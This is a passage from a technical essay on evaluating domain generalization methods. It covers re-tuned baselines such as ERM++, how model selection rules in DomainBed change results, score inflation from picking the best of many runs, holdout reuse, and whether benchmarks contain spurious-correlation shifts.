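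The older ERM numbers are still in use. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) lists ERM at 67.6% on Office-Home, with the same four domain scores as the older ERM row in Teterwak and colleagues' paper. ERM++ reaches 74.7% on Office-Home with a network of the same size, or 72.6% without the AugMix weights. The 2025 paper also compares its method with methods stronger than the old ERM baseline.

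### Giving the competing methods the same recipe

The objection that a better recipe might also help the competing methods applies to ERM++ too. The way to check is a two-way comparison, which trains both the baseline $B$ and the new method $N$ with the recipe ($+$) and without it ($-$). If $A$ is accuracy, the change in the method's lead is

$$I=\big[A(N,+)-A(B,+)\big]-\big[A(N,-)-A(B,-)\big]$$

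If $I$ is zero, the method adds as much to the strong baseline as to the weak one. If $I$ is negative, the method adds less to the strong baseline, which usually suggests that the method and the recipe provide some of the same benefit. If $I$ is positive, the method adds more to the strong baseline, so the method and the recipe work better together.

Cappio Borlino, D'Innocente and Tommasi (2021), in *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines*, ran this kind of comparison with style transfer, which repaints one training image in the style of another. A photograph of a dog might take on the look of a cartoon but keep the label "dog". The program converts both images to features, $f_c$ for the content image and $f_s$ for the style image, and gives the first the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the second:

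$$f_{cs}=\sigma(f_s)\,\frac{f_c-\mu(f_c)}{\sigma(f_c)}+\mu(f_s)$$

It then turns $f_{cs}$ back into an image. All the styles came from the training domains, so this gave the models no information about the unseen domain. The table shows the results on PACS with a ResNet-18. Rotation also trains the network to recognize which way up an image is, DG-MMLD matches features across groups of images, Epi-FCR is a form of meta-learning, and DDAIG generates images that fool a domain classifier.

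| Method | Ordinary augmentation (%) | Lead over baseline | With style transfer (%) | Lead over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.5 | | 84.3 | |
| Rotation | 80.6 | +2.1 | 83.8 | −0.6 |
| DG-MMLD | 81.8 | +3.3 | 82.7 | −1.6 |
| Epi-FCR | 81.5 | +3.0 | 82.2 | −2.2 |
| DDAIG | 79.7 | +1.2 | 83.6 | −0.7 |

The objection is partly right, since style transfer helped all four competing methods, by 0.7 to 4.0 points. But it helped the baseline by 5.8 points, and no method still outperformed it.

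The pattern has exceptions. With AlexNet, an older network, Rotation stayed 0.3 points ahead of the baseline. On VLCS, where all the domains are photographs, style transfer didn't help the baseline. Most of its benefit on PACS came from sketches, where the baseline rose from 67.0% to 81.6%. Cappio Borlino and colleagues kept the original papers' training settings for DG-MMLD, Epi-FCR and DDAIG, so these three methods might regain part of their lead if they were tuned for the style-transferred images.

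In Teterwak and colleagues' results, DIWA, which averages the weights of many separately trained models, added 3.8 points to ERM but only 0.4 to ERM++, a stronger baseline. MIRO, which keeps the network's features close to the pretrained ones, added 1.7 points to ERM and 0.5 to ERM++. DIWA removed about 11% of ERM's errors but only about 1% of ERM++'s, so having fewer errors left to fix explains little of the drop in its gain.

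Weight averaging, the idea behind DIWA, is still useful. It is also the most valuable part of ERM++, which probably already got most of the benefit from a version that needs less compute. MIRO still added 2.2 points on Terra Incognita and 1.6 on Office-Home, though it lost 1.0 on PACS.

A weak recipe can also hide a good method. In Napoli and Borin's motion-sensor experiments, several combinations of pretraining, network design and training objective produced a larger gain than the sum of the components' separate gains. A comparison that changes only one component at a time would miss this extra gain.

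### Weak baselines in other parts of machine learning

Metric learning trains networks to give similar images similar features, which is useful for image search. By 2020, papers often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) traced some of the low scores for older methods to a 2016 paper that had implemented them badly. Most later papers kept citing those scores. One widely cited paper also used a stronger network than its competitors, and that network was 7.6 points better on a dataset of bird photographs before any metric learning.

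Musgrave and colleagues tested every method with the same network and searched thoroughly for good settings for each. On birds, the 2006 method's top match was correct 68.1% of the time, a higher rate than any of the 13 other methods achieved. On cars, its top match was correct 81.8% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the best newer method. The newer methods had therefore improved accuracy somewhat, but had not come close to doubling it.

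A more recent case concerns optimizers, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training. Many papers claim that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that tuning just the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double its speed on a small model. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no new optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for the largest models tested, which had 1.2 billion parameters.

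Wen and colleagues also show why a fair comparison can require different settings for each method. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

Even a re-tuned baseline may have room to improve. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026), which re-tuned models that predict physical simulations, warns against using its own improved scores as targets. Those scores come from one search with training runs of at most twelve hours, and longer runs or a wider search might do better. Similarly, ERM++ keeps DomainBed's default learning rate and batch size, and Teterwak and colleagues think that better values might raise its accuracy further.

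## How does model selection create or erase a gain?

A search over 20 hyperparameter settings leaves researchers with at least 20 trained models, and they must choose one to report. In domain generalization, they have no validation images from the test domain, so they may have to predict from photographs, paintings and cartoons which model will do best on sketches. The selection rule they use can change which training method scores higher. On Colored MNIST, a dataset of tinted digits, invariant risk minimization (IRM) scored 0.2 points below ordinary training (ERM) under one common selection rule and 11.7 points above it under another.

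### Three selection rules

Some of the papers that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed don't describe how the researchers chose their hyperparameters, so the researchers may have used the test data. DomainBed therefore applies three explicit rules for choosing them.

With training-domain validation, researchers set aside a fifth of the images in each training domain and train on the rest. They pool the held-out images, measure every model's accuracy on them, and report the model with the highest score. This assumes that training and test examples follow similar distributions, so that the best model on photographs, paintings and cartoons is also close to the best on sketches.

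Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation imitates the shift when choosing hyperparameters. Suppose the training domains are photographs, paintings and cartoons. For each hyperparameter setting, researchers train three models, each on two of the domains, and test each model on the domain left out of its training. They average the three accuracies, choose the setting with the highest average, and use it to train a final model on all three domains. This method assumes that all the domains, including the unseen test domain, are like random draws from one larger population of domains.

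Oracle selection chooses a model using labelled images from the test domain. Without limits, this could turn into training on that domain, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each method only 20 queries of the test-domain validation set, one per hyperparameter setting. They also banned early stopping, which saves the model at the point in training where its validation accuracy peaks. They trained every model for the same number of steps and evaluated only the final checkpoint. They don't consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark methods. Its scores can be too high because it uses the test domain, or too low because the query limit leaves fewer models to choose from.

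ERM's average accuracy over the seven DomainBed datasets is 67.0% with training-domain validation, 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out validation and 68.9% with oracle selection. Most of the leave-one-domain-out shortfall comes from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, the averages are 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%, so the choice of selection rule usually changes ERM's accuracy by a percentage point or two.

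### Colored MNIST under the three rules

Each digit in Colored MNIST has one of two labels, so random guessing is right about 50% of the time. A digit's colour matches its label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. Its shape matches the label 75% of the time in all three. The table gives the accuracy on each domain when that domain was held out.

| Selection rule | Method | 90% domain | 80% domain | 10% domain | Average | IRM's lead |
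|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 | |
| | IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 | −0.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 | |
| | IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 | +2.1 |
| Oracle selection | ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 | |
| | IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 | +11.7 |

Almost all of IRM's 11.7-point lead comes from the 10% domain. When that domain is hidden, a model that relies on colour scores about 85% on the pooled validation images, while a model that relies on shape scores at most about 75%. Training-domain validation therefore favours the colour model, which then scores 10% on the hidden domain. The IRM search also produced models that scored about 65% there, but identifying them required labelled data from the hidden domain.

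The low scores for leave-one-domain-out selection probably have a different cause, which is that it favours settings that barely learn. Suppose the 90% domain is hidden, leaving the 80% and 10% domains for training. A model trained on only one of these tends to learn a colour rule that fails on the other, where it scores 10% or 20%, while a model that has learned nothing scores 50%. This would explain why so many of the final scores are just under 50%.

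Colored MNIST also changes IRM's overall rank against ERM. Across all seven datasets, IRM trails ERM by 1.0 point with training-domain validation and leads it by 0.3 with oracle selection. Without Colored MNIST, IRM trails by 1.8 points even with oracle selection.

A careless paper could report a much larger gain, 18.2 points, by comparing IRM's score with oracle selection (70.2%) to ERM's score with training-domain validation (52.0%). If both methods use oracle selection, IRM scores 11.7 points higher than ERM, and the other 6.5 points come from selection. If both use training-domain validation, IRM scores 0.2 points lower than ERM, and selection accounts for 18.4 points. Both calculations are correct, because IRM helped on this dataset only if the researcher could recognize the good model.

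A compromise is to reserve a separate domain for validation. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) does this, and in some of its experiments gives the validation domain a spurious correlation whose strength is between those of the training and test domains. The researcher needs an extra domain and has to know roughly how the test domain will differ.

### Why a method needs its own selection rule

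Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalization method without a selection rule is incomplete. They say that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, because any model parameter could be treated as a hyperparameter. Like any learning problem, it requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data, and finding reasonable such assumptions is the core of domain generalization research. For example, a paper that proposes IRM's penalty without a way to set its weight $\lambda$ leaves part of the problem to the user.

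Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that whoever proposes a method also specify how to select its models. They recommend that researchers who use oracle selection label the results as such and state how they limited access to the test domain. They accept oracle results as an interim step for methods that are still incomplete, as long as nobody compares those results with baselines tuned without an oracle.

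Practice since then varies. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) fixes its selection measures before looking at the shifted test images and reports the oracle's choice only for reference. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) still uses test-domain validation for Colored MNIST, but discloses this. *WOODS* (2022), a time-series benchmark, reports both training-domain and test-domain validation on its synthetic datasets, so readers can at least see how much the choice of validation data matters.

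If each method comes with its own selection rule, as it would under the first recommendation, a comparison between two methods no longer shows whether the training idea or the selection rule caused the difference in performance. The remedy is to try the new rule on ERM as well.

### Selection rules designed for domain generalization

Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, propose a rule that considers more than accuracy. For a network $f$ that turns images into features, let $C(f)$ be the classification error on the training domains and $D(f)$ the mismatch between the training and unseen domains after the network has processed them. The smallest mismatch possible with an error of at most $\Delta$ is

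$$T(\Delta)=\min_f D(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(f)\le\Delta$$

A stricter limit on the error leaves fewer networks to choose from, so the smallest possible mismatch can only stay the same or grow. Lyu and colleagues also prove that $T$ is convex, which means that each further cut in error raises the smallest possible mismatch by at least as much as the previous cut of the same size. They conclude that no model can minimize both error and mismatch at once. The theorem does not establish this, because $T$ could be flat, in which case there would be no trade-off.

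Nobody can measure the mismatch with a domain they haven't seen, so the rule uses the mismatch between the training domains, measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Researchers compute, on validation data,

$$L=0.8\,L_{\text{classification}}+0.2\,L_{\text{MMD}}$$

and choose the model with the lowest $L$. For each hyperparameter setting they first discard the 5% of checkpoints with the lowest classification loss and the half with the highest. Lyu and colleagues compared this with training-domain validation for 12 methods. On Colored MNIST they used only the domain where the colours are reversed.

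| Dataset | Methods that improved | Average change (points) | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 of 12 | −0.4 | +2.0 | −4.4 |
| VLCS | 8 of 12 | +0.5 | +3.2 | −2.5 |
| Colored MNIST | 9 of 12 | +1.3 | +5.4 | −0.5 |

Counting how many methods improved overstates the rule's benefit. On PACS, the rule improved most of the methods but lowered the average score, because its losses were larger than its gains. The best score on Colored MNIST was 15.6%, still far worse than guessing. ERM was not among the 12 methods, so the results don't show whether better selection would put the specialized methods ahead of it. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they set the 0.8 and 0.2 by hand and that the best values may differ between datasets.

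A more successful idea is to create artificial shifts for validation. In *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024) study the case where only one training domain, such as photographs, is available. They alter each validation image in ten ways, drawing on 76 types of alteration, and select the model that does best on the altered images. If a method also trains on such alterations, they use half of the types for training and the other half for validation, then swap the halves.

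Averaged over seven combinations of dataset and network, the models selected this way reached over 98% of the accuracy of the oracle's choices. When Efthymiadis and colleagues compared published methods, their own method and the baseline, validation accuracy on unaltered images had a weak negative correlation with test accuracy. Using altered images instead led them to choose a method that was 22.2 points more accurate on PACS. When they tuned only the learning rate, the relative benefit was 1.6%. The rule depends on the alterations resembling the real shift, which is more plausible for a change of visual style than, for example, a reversed link between colour and label. It also overestimated one published method, probably because that method had trained on some of the same alterations.

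There is little good evidence that validating on a held-out domain selects better models than validating on familiar ones. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tests whether models can recognize new combinations of familiar attributes. Ordinary validation usually selected better models than validation on a held-out combination, but its choices were still 9.26% less accurate than the oracle's on average.

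Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested the idea more strictly. He used VLCS and Office-Home to design a rule that takes the 16 best of 64 settings by pooled validation, then picks the one with the highest leave-one-domain-out score. That score is the average accuracy over the held-out domains minus its standard deviation, which favours consistent settings. He then froze the rule and tried it on two datasets he hadn't used, Terra Incognita and SVIRO (synthetic car-interior images). Its average gain over pooled validation was 0.10 points (95% interval −0.69 to +0.96). It did better on five of the 14 test domains and worse on nine, even though every setting it chose had a better leave-one-domain-out score than the one pooled validation chose.

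Zaveri suggests several explanations without claiming to have separated them. The differences between the training domains may not resemble the shift to the new one. Leave-one-domain-out also evaluates models trained on two domains, while the final model will train on three, and the best settings may differ between the two cases. A penalty on variability may mostly respond to noise. The interval is wide enough that the rule could still help or harm slightly.

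### The best of many noisy scores

Validation data may not show which model is best on the test domain. Selection can also produce a gain by luck alone. Suppose a researcher tries $n$ settings that all have the same true accuracy $\mu$, and reports the highest measured score. Each score is $X_i=\mu+\sigma Z_i$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and the $Z_i$ are independent standard normal draws.

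The largest of the $n$ draws is below some value $z$ only if all of them are, which has probability $\Phi(z)^n$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest draw, and averaging over that density gives

$$\mathbb E\big[\max_i X_i\big]=\mu+\sigma m_n,\qquad m_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The integral has no simple general formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it. With noise of one percentage point, the best score is too high by these amounts on average:

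| Settings tried | Average inflation (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 150 | 2.65 |

*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation $m_n\approx(0.2069\ln\ln n+0.942)^4$, which matches the figures for 20 and 150 settings to within 0.01.

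Suppose two methods are equally good and each method's score varies between tries with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the new method's score is the best of 20 tries and the baseline gets only one, the new method will appear 1.9 points better on average. With 150 tries against 20, the false gain is 0.8 points. If both methods get the same number of tries and have the same noise, the inflation cancels on average. The inflation grows slowly with the number of tries but in direct proportion to the noise, so it is especially large on noisy tests. On Terra Incognita, Zaveri found a typical standard deviation of 2.25 points between models trained with the same settings and different seeds. With that much noise, the best of 20 equally good settings would look 4.2 points better than it is.

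These figures are close to a worst case. When some settings really are better than others, the highest score reflects quality as well as luck. Models tested on the same images also share some errors, which don't affect the difference between their scores.

Scoring the winner again on fresh data removes the inflation. Let $I$ be the setting that won and $Y_i$ the score of setting $i$ on new data. The new errors are independent of the choice, so

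$$\mathbb E[Y_I]=\sum_i P(I=i)\,\mathbb E[Y_i]=\mu$$

If the settings differ in quality, the winner's score on fresh test data is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. But a lucky seed can produce a model that is better than its training recipe usually yields, and fresh test data won't remove that advantage. To measure the recipe, the researcher has to train it again with new seeds.

In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a fifth of the test domain's images for oracle selection and computed the final scores on the rest. IRM's 11.7-point lead on Colored MNIST therefore comes from information about the test domain that a user wouldn't have, not from selecting models that happened to do well on the scored images.

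Public leaderboards often lack this protection. Chatbot Arena rates language models by having people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best, and that Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck could contribute, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is a 95% interval, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high on average. Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, so the actual inflation is unknown.

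### How repeated use wears out a test set

The calculation above assumes that the researcher fixes the list of candidates in advance. In practice, people look at a test result, change the method and test again, so the test data influence the design. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how much sooner a test set can become unreliable when it is reused this way than when the list is fixed.

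One experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. No classifier can be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data of this kind. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that were correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, took the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and had them vote on each label. This classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set. With 10,000 examples, chance variation in a single classifier's accuracy has a standard deviation of only half a percentage point, so picking the best of a fixed list of classifiers would practically never give 63%. The analyst reached that score by combining 500 weak chance correlations, all selected partly because they had the same direction in the holdout set.

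Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, which gives out as little information as possible. In their algorithm, Thresholdout, a program keeps the holdout data and answers the analyst's queries as follows:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The program computes it on both the training set and the holdout set.
3. If the two values differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, the program returns the training value. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
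4. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout value with random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget is gone, the program stops answering.

Queries on which the training and holdout results agree don't use up the holdout set, so the number of queries can grow exponentially with the set's size, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the holdout set but made the reported accuracy less precise, so that it could be off by up to 4 points.

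Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention this kind of tool as an alternative to their limit of 20 queries, but it would need some adaptation. If the training set holds photographs and the holdout set holds sketches, a model's accuracy on the two will differ by far more than the threshold nearly every time, and the budget will soon run out. The program would need a better first guess than training accuracy, and the theory allows that guess to come from another source.

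Selection rules can also overfit to the datasets used to choose them. After his main test, Zaveri compared ten rules on his four datasets, repeatedly choosing a rule by its results on three and scoring it on the fourth. On average, the chosen rules did 0.4 points worse than plain pooled validation, mainly because of a 1.9-point loss on VLCS. Four datasets are too few for a firm conclusion, but the same risk arises whenever a person, or an AI agent doing automated alignment research, keeps revising a method against the same benchmarks.

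Researchers have tested methods on the same four PACS styles since 2017. Testing on a few thousand new sketches would correct for any luck with the old ones, but it wouldn't show whether the methods that survived those years of selection also work on a style outside PACS.

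## Does the test contain the shift that matters?

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) and several other domain generalization methods are designed to stop a model from relying on spurious correlations. This can raise test accuracy only if the correlations weaken or reverse in the test domain, and on most of the popular datasets they seem to stay useful. Ordinary training (ERM) may therefore score higher on those datasets even if the other methods do reduce this reliance. The test images may also resemble the pretraining data so closely that the model faces little shift.

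### Accuracy on the line

Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually also more accurate on unfamiliar data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, measured how regular this pattern is with more than 3,000 models. They trained many different models on data from one source, then tested each on new examples from that source and on examples from another. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, the models usually fell close to a straight line:

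$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})+b$$

Here $\text{acc}_{\text{in}}$ and $\text{acc}_{\text{out}}$ are the in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies. The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, which makes the line straighter.

For ImageNet models tested on a new copy of the ImageNet test set, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. For satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%, even though the score there was accuracy in the region of the world where the model did worst. The fit was looser for wildlife-camera photographs from new locations, at 88% for pretrained models and 54% for models trained from scratch. On several of the datasets, Miller and colleagues also varied the hyperparameters, the length of training and the number of training images,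 which moved models along the line but not off it.

This makes a raw gain on shifted data hard to interpret, because anything that improves a model at its original task will probably produce one. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore define the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\big)$$

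where $\beta(x)$ is the out-of-distribution accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with in-distribution accuracy $x$.

Suppose the line has $a=1$ and $b=-0.5$. A baseline with 80% in-distribution accuracy has $\Phi^{-1}(0.80)=0.84$. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.34, and $\Phi(0.34)$ is about 63.4%. The table adds two invented methods.

| Model | In-distribution (%) | Predicted out-of-distribution (%) | Measured out-of-distribution (%) | Raw gain | Effective robustness |
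|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80.0 | 63.4 | 63.4 | | 0 |
| Method A | 85.0 | 70.4 | 70.4 | +7.0 | 0 |
| Method B | 80.0 | 63.4 | 67.0 | +3.6 | +3.6 |

Method A's 7-point gain is real, and somebody who needs accuracy on the new data should prefer it to method B. But a larger network or more training data might have produced the same gain, so it doesn't support a claim that method A deals with the shift. (General capability can confound the safety scores of language models in much the same way.)

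Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models, including 86 built with techniques meant to improve robustness. Most of these techniques gave no effective robustness to natural changes in the images. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied datasets, which added one or two points in the best cases, though one model trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness. Success on artificially altered images, such as noisy or blurred ones, at best weakly predicted success on natural shifts.

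Positive effective robustness isn't enough either. Taori and colleagues tested models on the hardest frame from each of many short video sequences. Models trained to withstand tiny adversarial changes to an image averaged 6.7 points above the line. Yet among ResNet-50 networks, one standard type, this training lowered accuracy on the hardest frames by an average of 8.5 points. The models looked robust only because their accuracy on easier frames had dropped even more.

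### Why a rising line is a warning

In one medical dataset, many of the X-rays that show a collapsed lung also show a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to rely on the tubes. Such a model could do well on this dataset and still miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. If the test set contained mainly untreated patients, the models that relied most on tubes would have the highest in-distribution accuracy and the lowest test accuracy, so a line fitted to the two accuracies across models would slope downwards.

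Accuracy on the line is the opposite pattern. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a test set that shows this pattern is unsuitable for measuring robustness to spurious correlations. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes such a condition, which requires the spurious correlation to reverse in the test data or its signal to become weak enough relative to the noise.

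A small example shows how weak that is. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. In every domain, a reliable feature equals $y$ plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. A shortcut feature equals $s\,y$ plus independent noise of the same size, with $s=1$ in training and some other value in the test domain. The best classifier in training adds the two features and predicts the sign of the sum. Its test accuracy is $\Phi\big((1+s)/\sqrt2\big)$. A classifier that ignores the shortcut has an accuracy of $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%, in every domain.

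| Strength of the shortcut in the test domain ($s$) | Uses both features (%) | Ignores the shortcut (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.7 | 88.5 | 84.1 |
| 0.2 | 80.2 | 84.1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 50.0 | 84.1 |

The two classifiers are equally accurate at $s=\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.41, so the shortcut can lose more than half its strength before a model benefits from ignoring it. At $s=0.7$, the spurious correlation has weakened and ERM's accuracy has dropped by 3.6 points, but a method that removed the shortcut perfectly would still be 4.4 points less accurate than ERM.

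Salaudeen and colleagues checked image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They call these datasets misspecified, or unsuitable for this purpose. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a dataset with built-in spurious correlations, describes related gaps in two other datasets. The satellite images in WILDS have different label frequencies inside and outside Africa, but the test images differ mainly because they are several years newer. Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, has a strong spurious correlation but no unseen domain.

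ERM's strong DomainBed results on PACS or Office-Home don't show that IRM fails when a correlation reverses, because those datasets probably don't test for a reversal. But that limitation doesn't restore the gains that earlier papers claimed on the same datasets, and it isn't evidence that the methods succeed elsewhere. On Colored MNIST, which does reverse a correlation, IRM needed oracle selection to beat ERM clearly. The misspecified datasets are still useful to people who expect a new camera or drawing style but not a reversal.

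### Tests without a rising line

Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals, was one of Miller and colleagues' exceptions. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new one, and Miller and colleagues saw no clear trend. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues looked more closely at the same kind of models and found that accuracy at the new hospital tended to fall as accuracy at the training hospitals rose.

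Teney and colleagues retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, using ten seeds for each and between one and ten passes through the data. Within most of the networks, models trained for more passes tended to be slightly more accurate at the familiar hospitals and less accurate at the new one. The trend became obvious when they added models trained to rely on different features. It vanished when they pooled all ten networks and kept only the models from the last pass, because differences between the networks hid the effect of longer training. They also found inverse correlations on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds and a collection of research abstracts from different periods.

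Even when models with higher in-distribution accuracy do better on a test set overall, the trend can reverse within parts of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples that show this reversal. Some of the groups they found contain over half of the test set. Because they looked for such groups deliberately, their results show that reversals exist in these datasets but not how often a user would encounter them.

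The missing line doesn't prove that a test is good, though. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative. A researcher who picks a dataset only because it has no rising line may therefore end up testing robustness to wrong labels. It is safer to name the suspected shortcut and check that it changes between training and test.

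Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders look for natural interventions, which are events such as a pandemic that change correlations without the researcher's involvement. They also advise researchers to prefer datasets without accuracy on the line, to avoid averaging over datasets that behave differently, and to reconsider selecting models on data that don't reflect the intended use. The last point matters because, on datasets where accuracy in the new domain tends to fall as accuracy on familiar data rises, choosing the model that does best on familiar data tends to pick one of the worse models for the new domain.

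### Hospital records with a reversed correlation

The 2021 hospital comparison, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, tested ERM and seven alternatives with and without a reversed correlation. In one task, models used data from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The researchers trained the models on patients from three regions of the United States and tested them on patients from the South. They measured AUROC, which is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, and is 0.5 for random guessing.

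Without any added correlation, ERM scored 0.879 on the South, while a model trained on patients from the South scored 0.852. Changing regions evidently did no harm, so this version of the test couldn't show whether any method handles a harmful shift.

The researchers then added a column to the records that copied the outcome with some entries flipped. In the South, the column matched the outcome for only 10% of patients. They varied how often it matched in the training regions. They selected models in two ways, by validating on the training regions and by validating on a separate group of patients for whom the column matched half the time.

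| Column right in training, on average | Model selection | ERM | Best of seven alternatives | ERM without the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Training regions | 0.305 | 0.400 (IGA) | 0.879 |
| 70% | Training regions | 0.694 | 0.726 (IGA) | 0.879 |
| 50% | Training regions | 0.865 | 0.872 (CORAL) | 0.879 |
| 90% | Separate group | 0.678 | 0.733 (IRM) | 0.871 |
| 70% | Separate group | 0.697 | 0.757 (IGA) | 0.871 |
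| 50% | Separate group | 0.865 | 0.868 (IRM) | 0.871 |

In the first row, all seven alternatives beat ERM, which supports the argument that the usual datasets hide their benefits, but all seven did worse than guessing. The best closed about a sixth of the gap between ERM and a model that never saw the misleading column. Selecting on the separate group raised ERM's score by 0.373, nearly four times the gain from the best alternative. With a 70% column, the best alternative's lead under training-region validation was 0.032, about one standard deviation between repeats.

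A more realistic reversal gave the methods even less of an advantage. The researchers selected patients so that death rates in the training regions were 60% to 80% for men and at most 15% for women, while in the South they were 10% for men and 50% for women. ERM scored 0.766 and the best alternative scored 0.782. When the models received each patient's gender as an input, the scores fell to 0.652 and 0.657.

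A method that protects against a reversal can also score lower than ERM when there isn't one. IGA, which aligns the training gradients from different domains, was the best method in three rows of the table. On chest X-rays from a hospital outside the United States, with no added correlation, it scored 0.794 and ERM scored 0.862.

The results may be weak partly because the training regions differed too little for the methods to exploit. In the first row, the column was right 100%, 90% and 80% of the time in the three regions, so it predicted very well in all of them. In a similar experiment with a misleading numerical feature, larger differences between the training regions helped most methods and raised ERM from 0.388 to 0.556. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) also reports that, on Colored MNIST, adding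 a training domain with reversed colours brought the worst domain's accuracy much closer to the typical accuracy.

### Average error and worst-case error

Even when a test contains the right shift, the way researchers combine results across domains can decide which method wins. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, give an example with two classification rules. The first has an error rate of 0.3 in every domain. The second makes no errors in half of the domains and has an error rate of 0.5, the same as guessing, in the rest.

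If the domains are equally large, the second rule's average error is

$$\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(0.5)=0.25$$

This is below 0.3, so ERM picks the second rule. A benchmark that reports average accuracy will also rank that rule higher. If the second rule fails in a fraction $q$ of the domains, its average error is $0.5q$, so ERM selects it whenever $q$ is below 0.6. A hospital group that needs a usable diagnosis everywhere would want the first rule, because its worst-case error is lower (0.3 against 0.5).

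The alternative that Dwork and colleagues analyse picks the rule whose worst training domain is least bad:

$$\hat h=\arg\min_h\;\max_{d}\;\widehat{\text{err}}_d(h)$$

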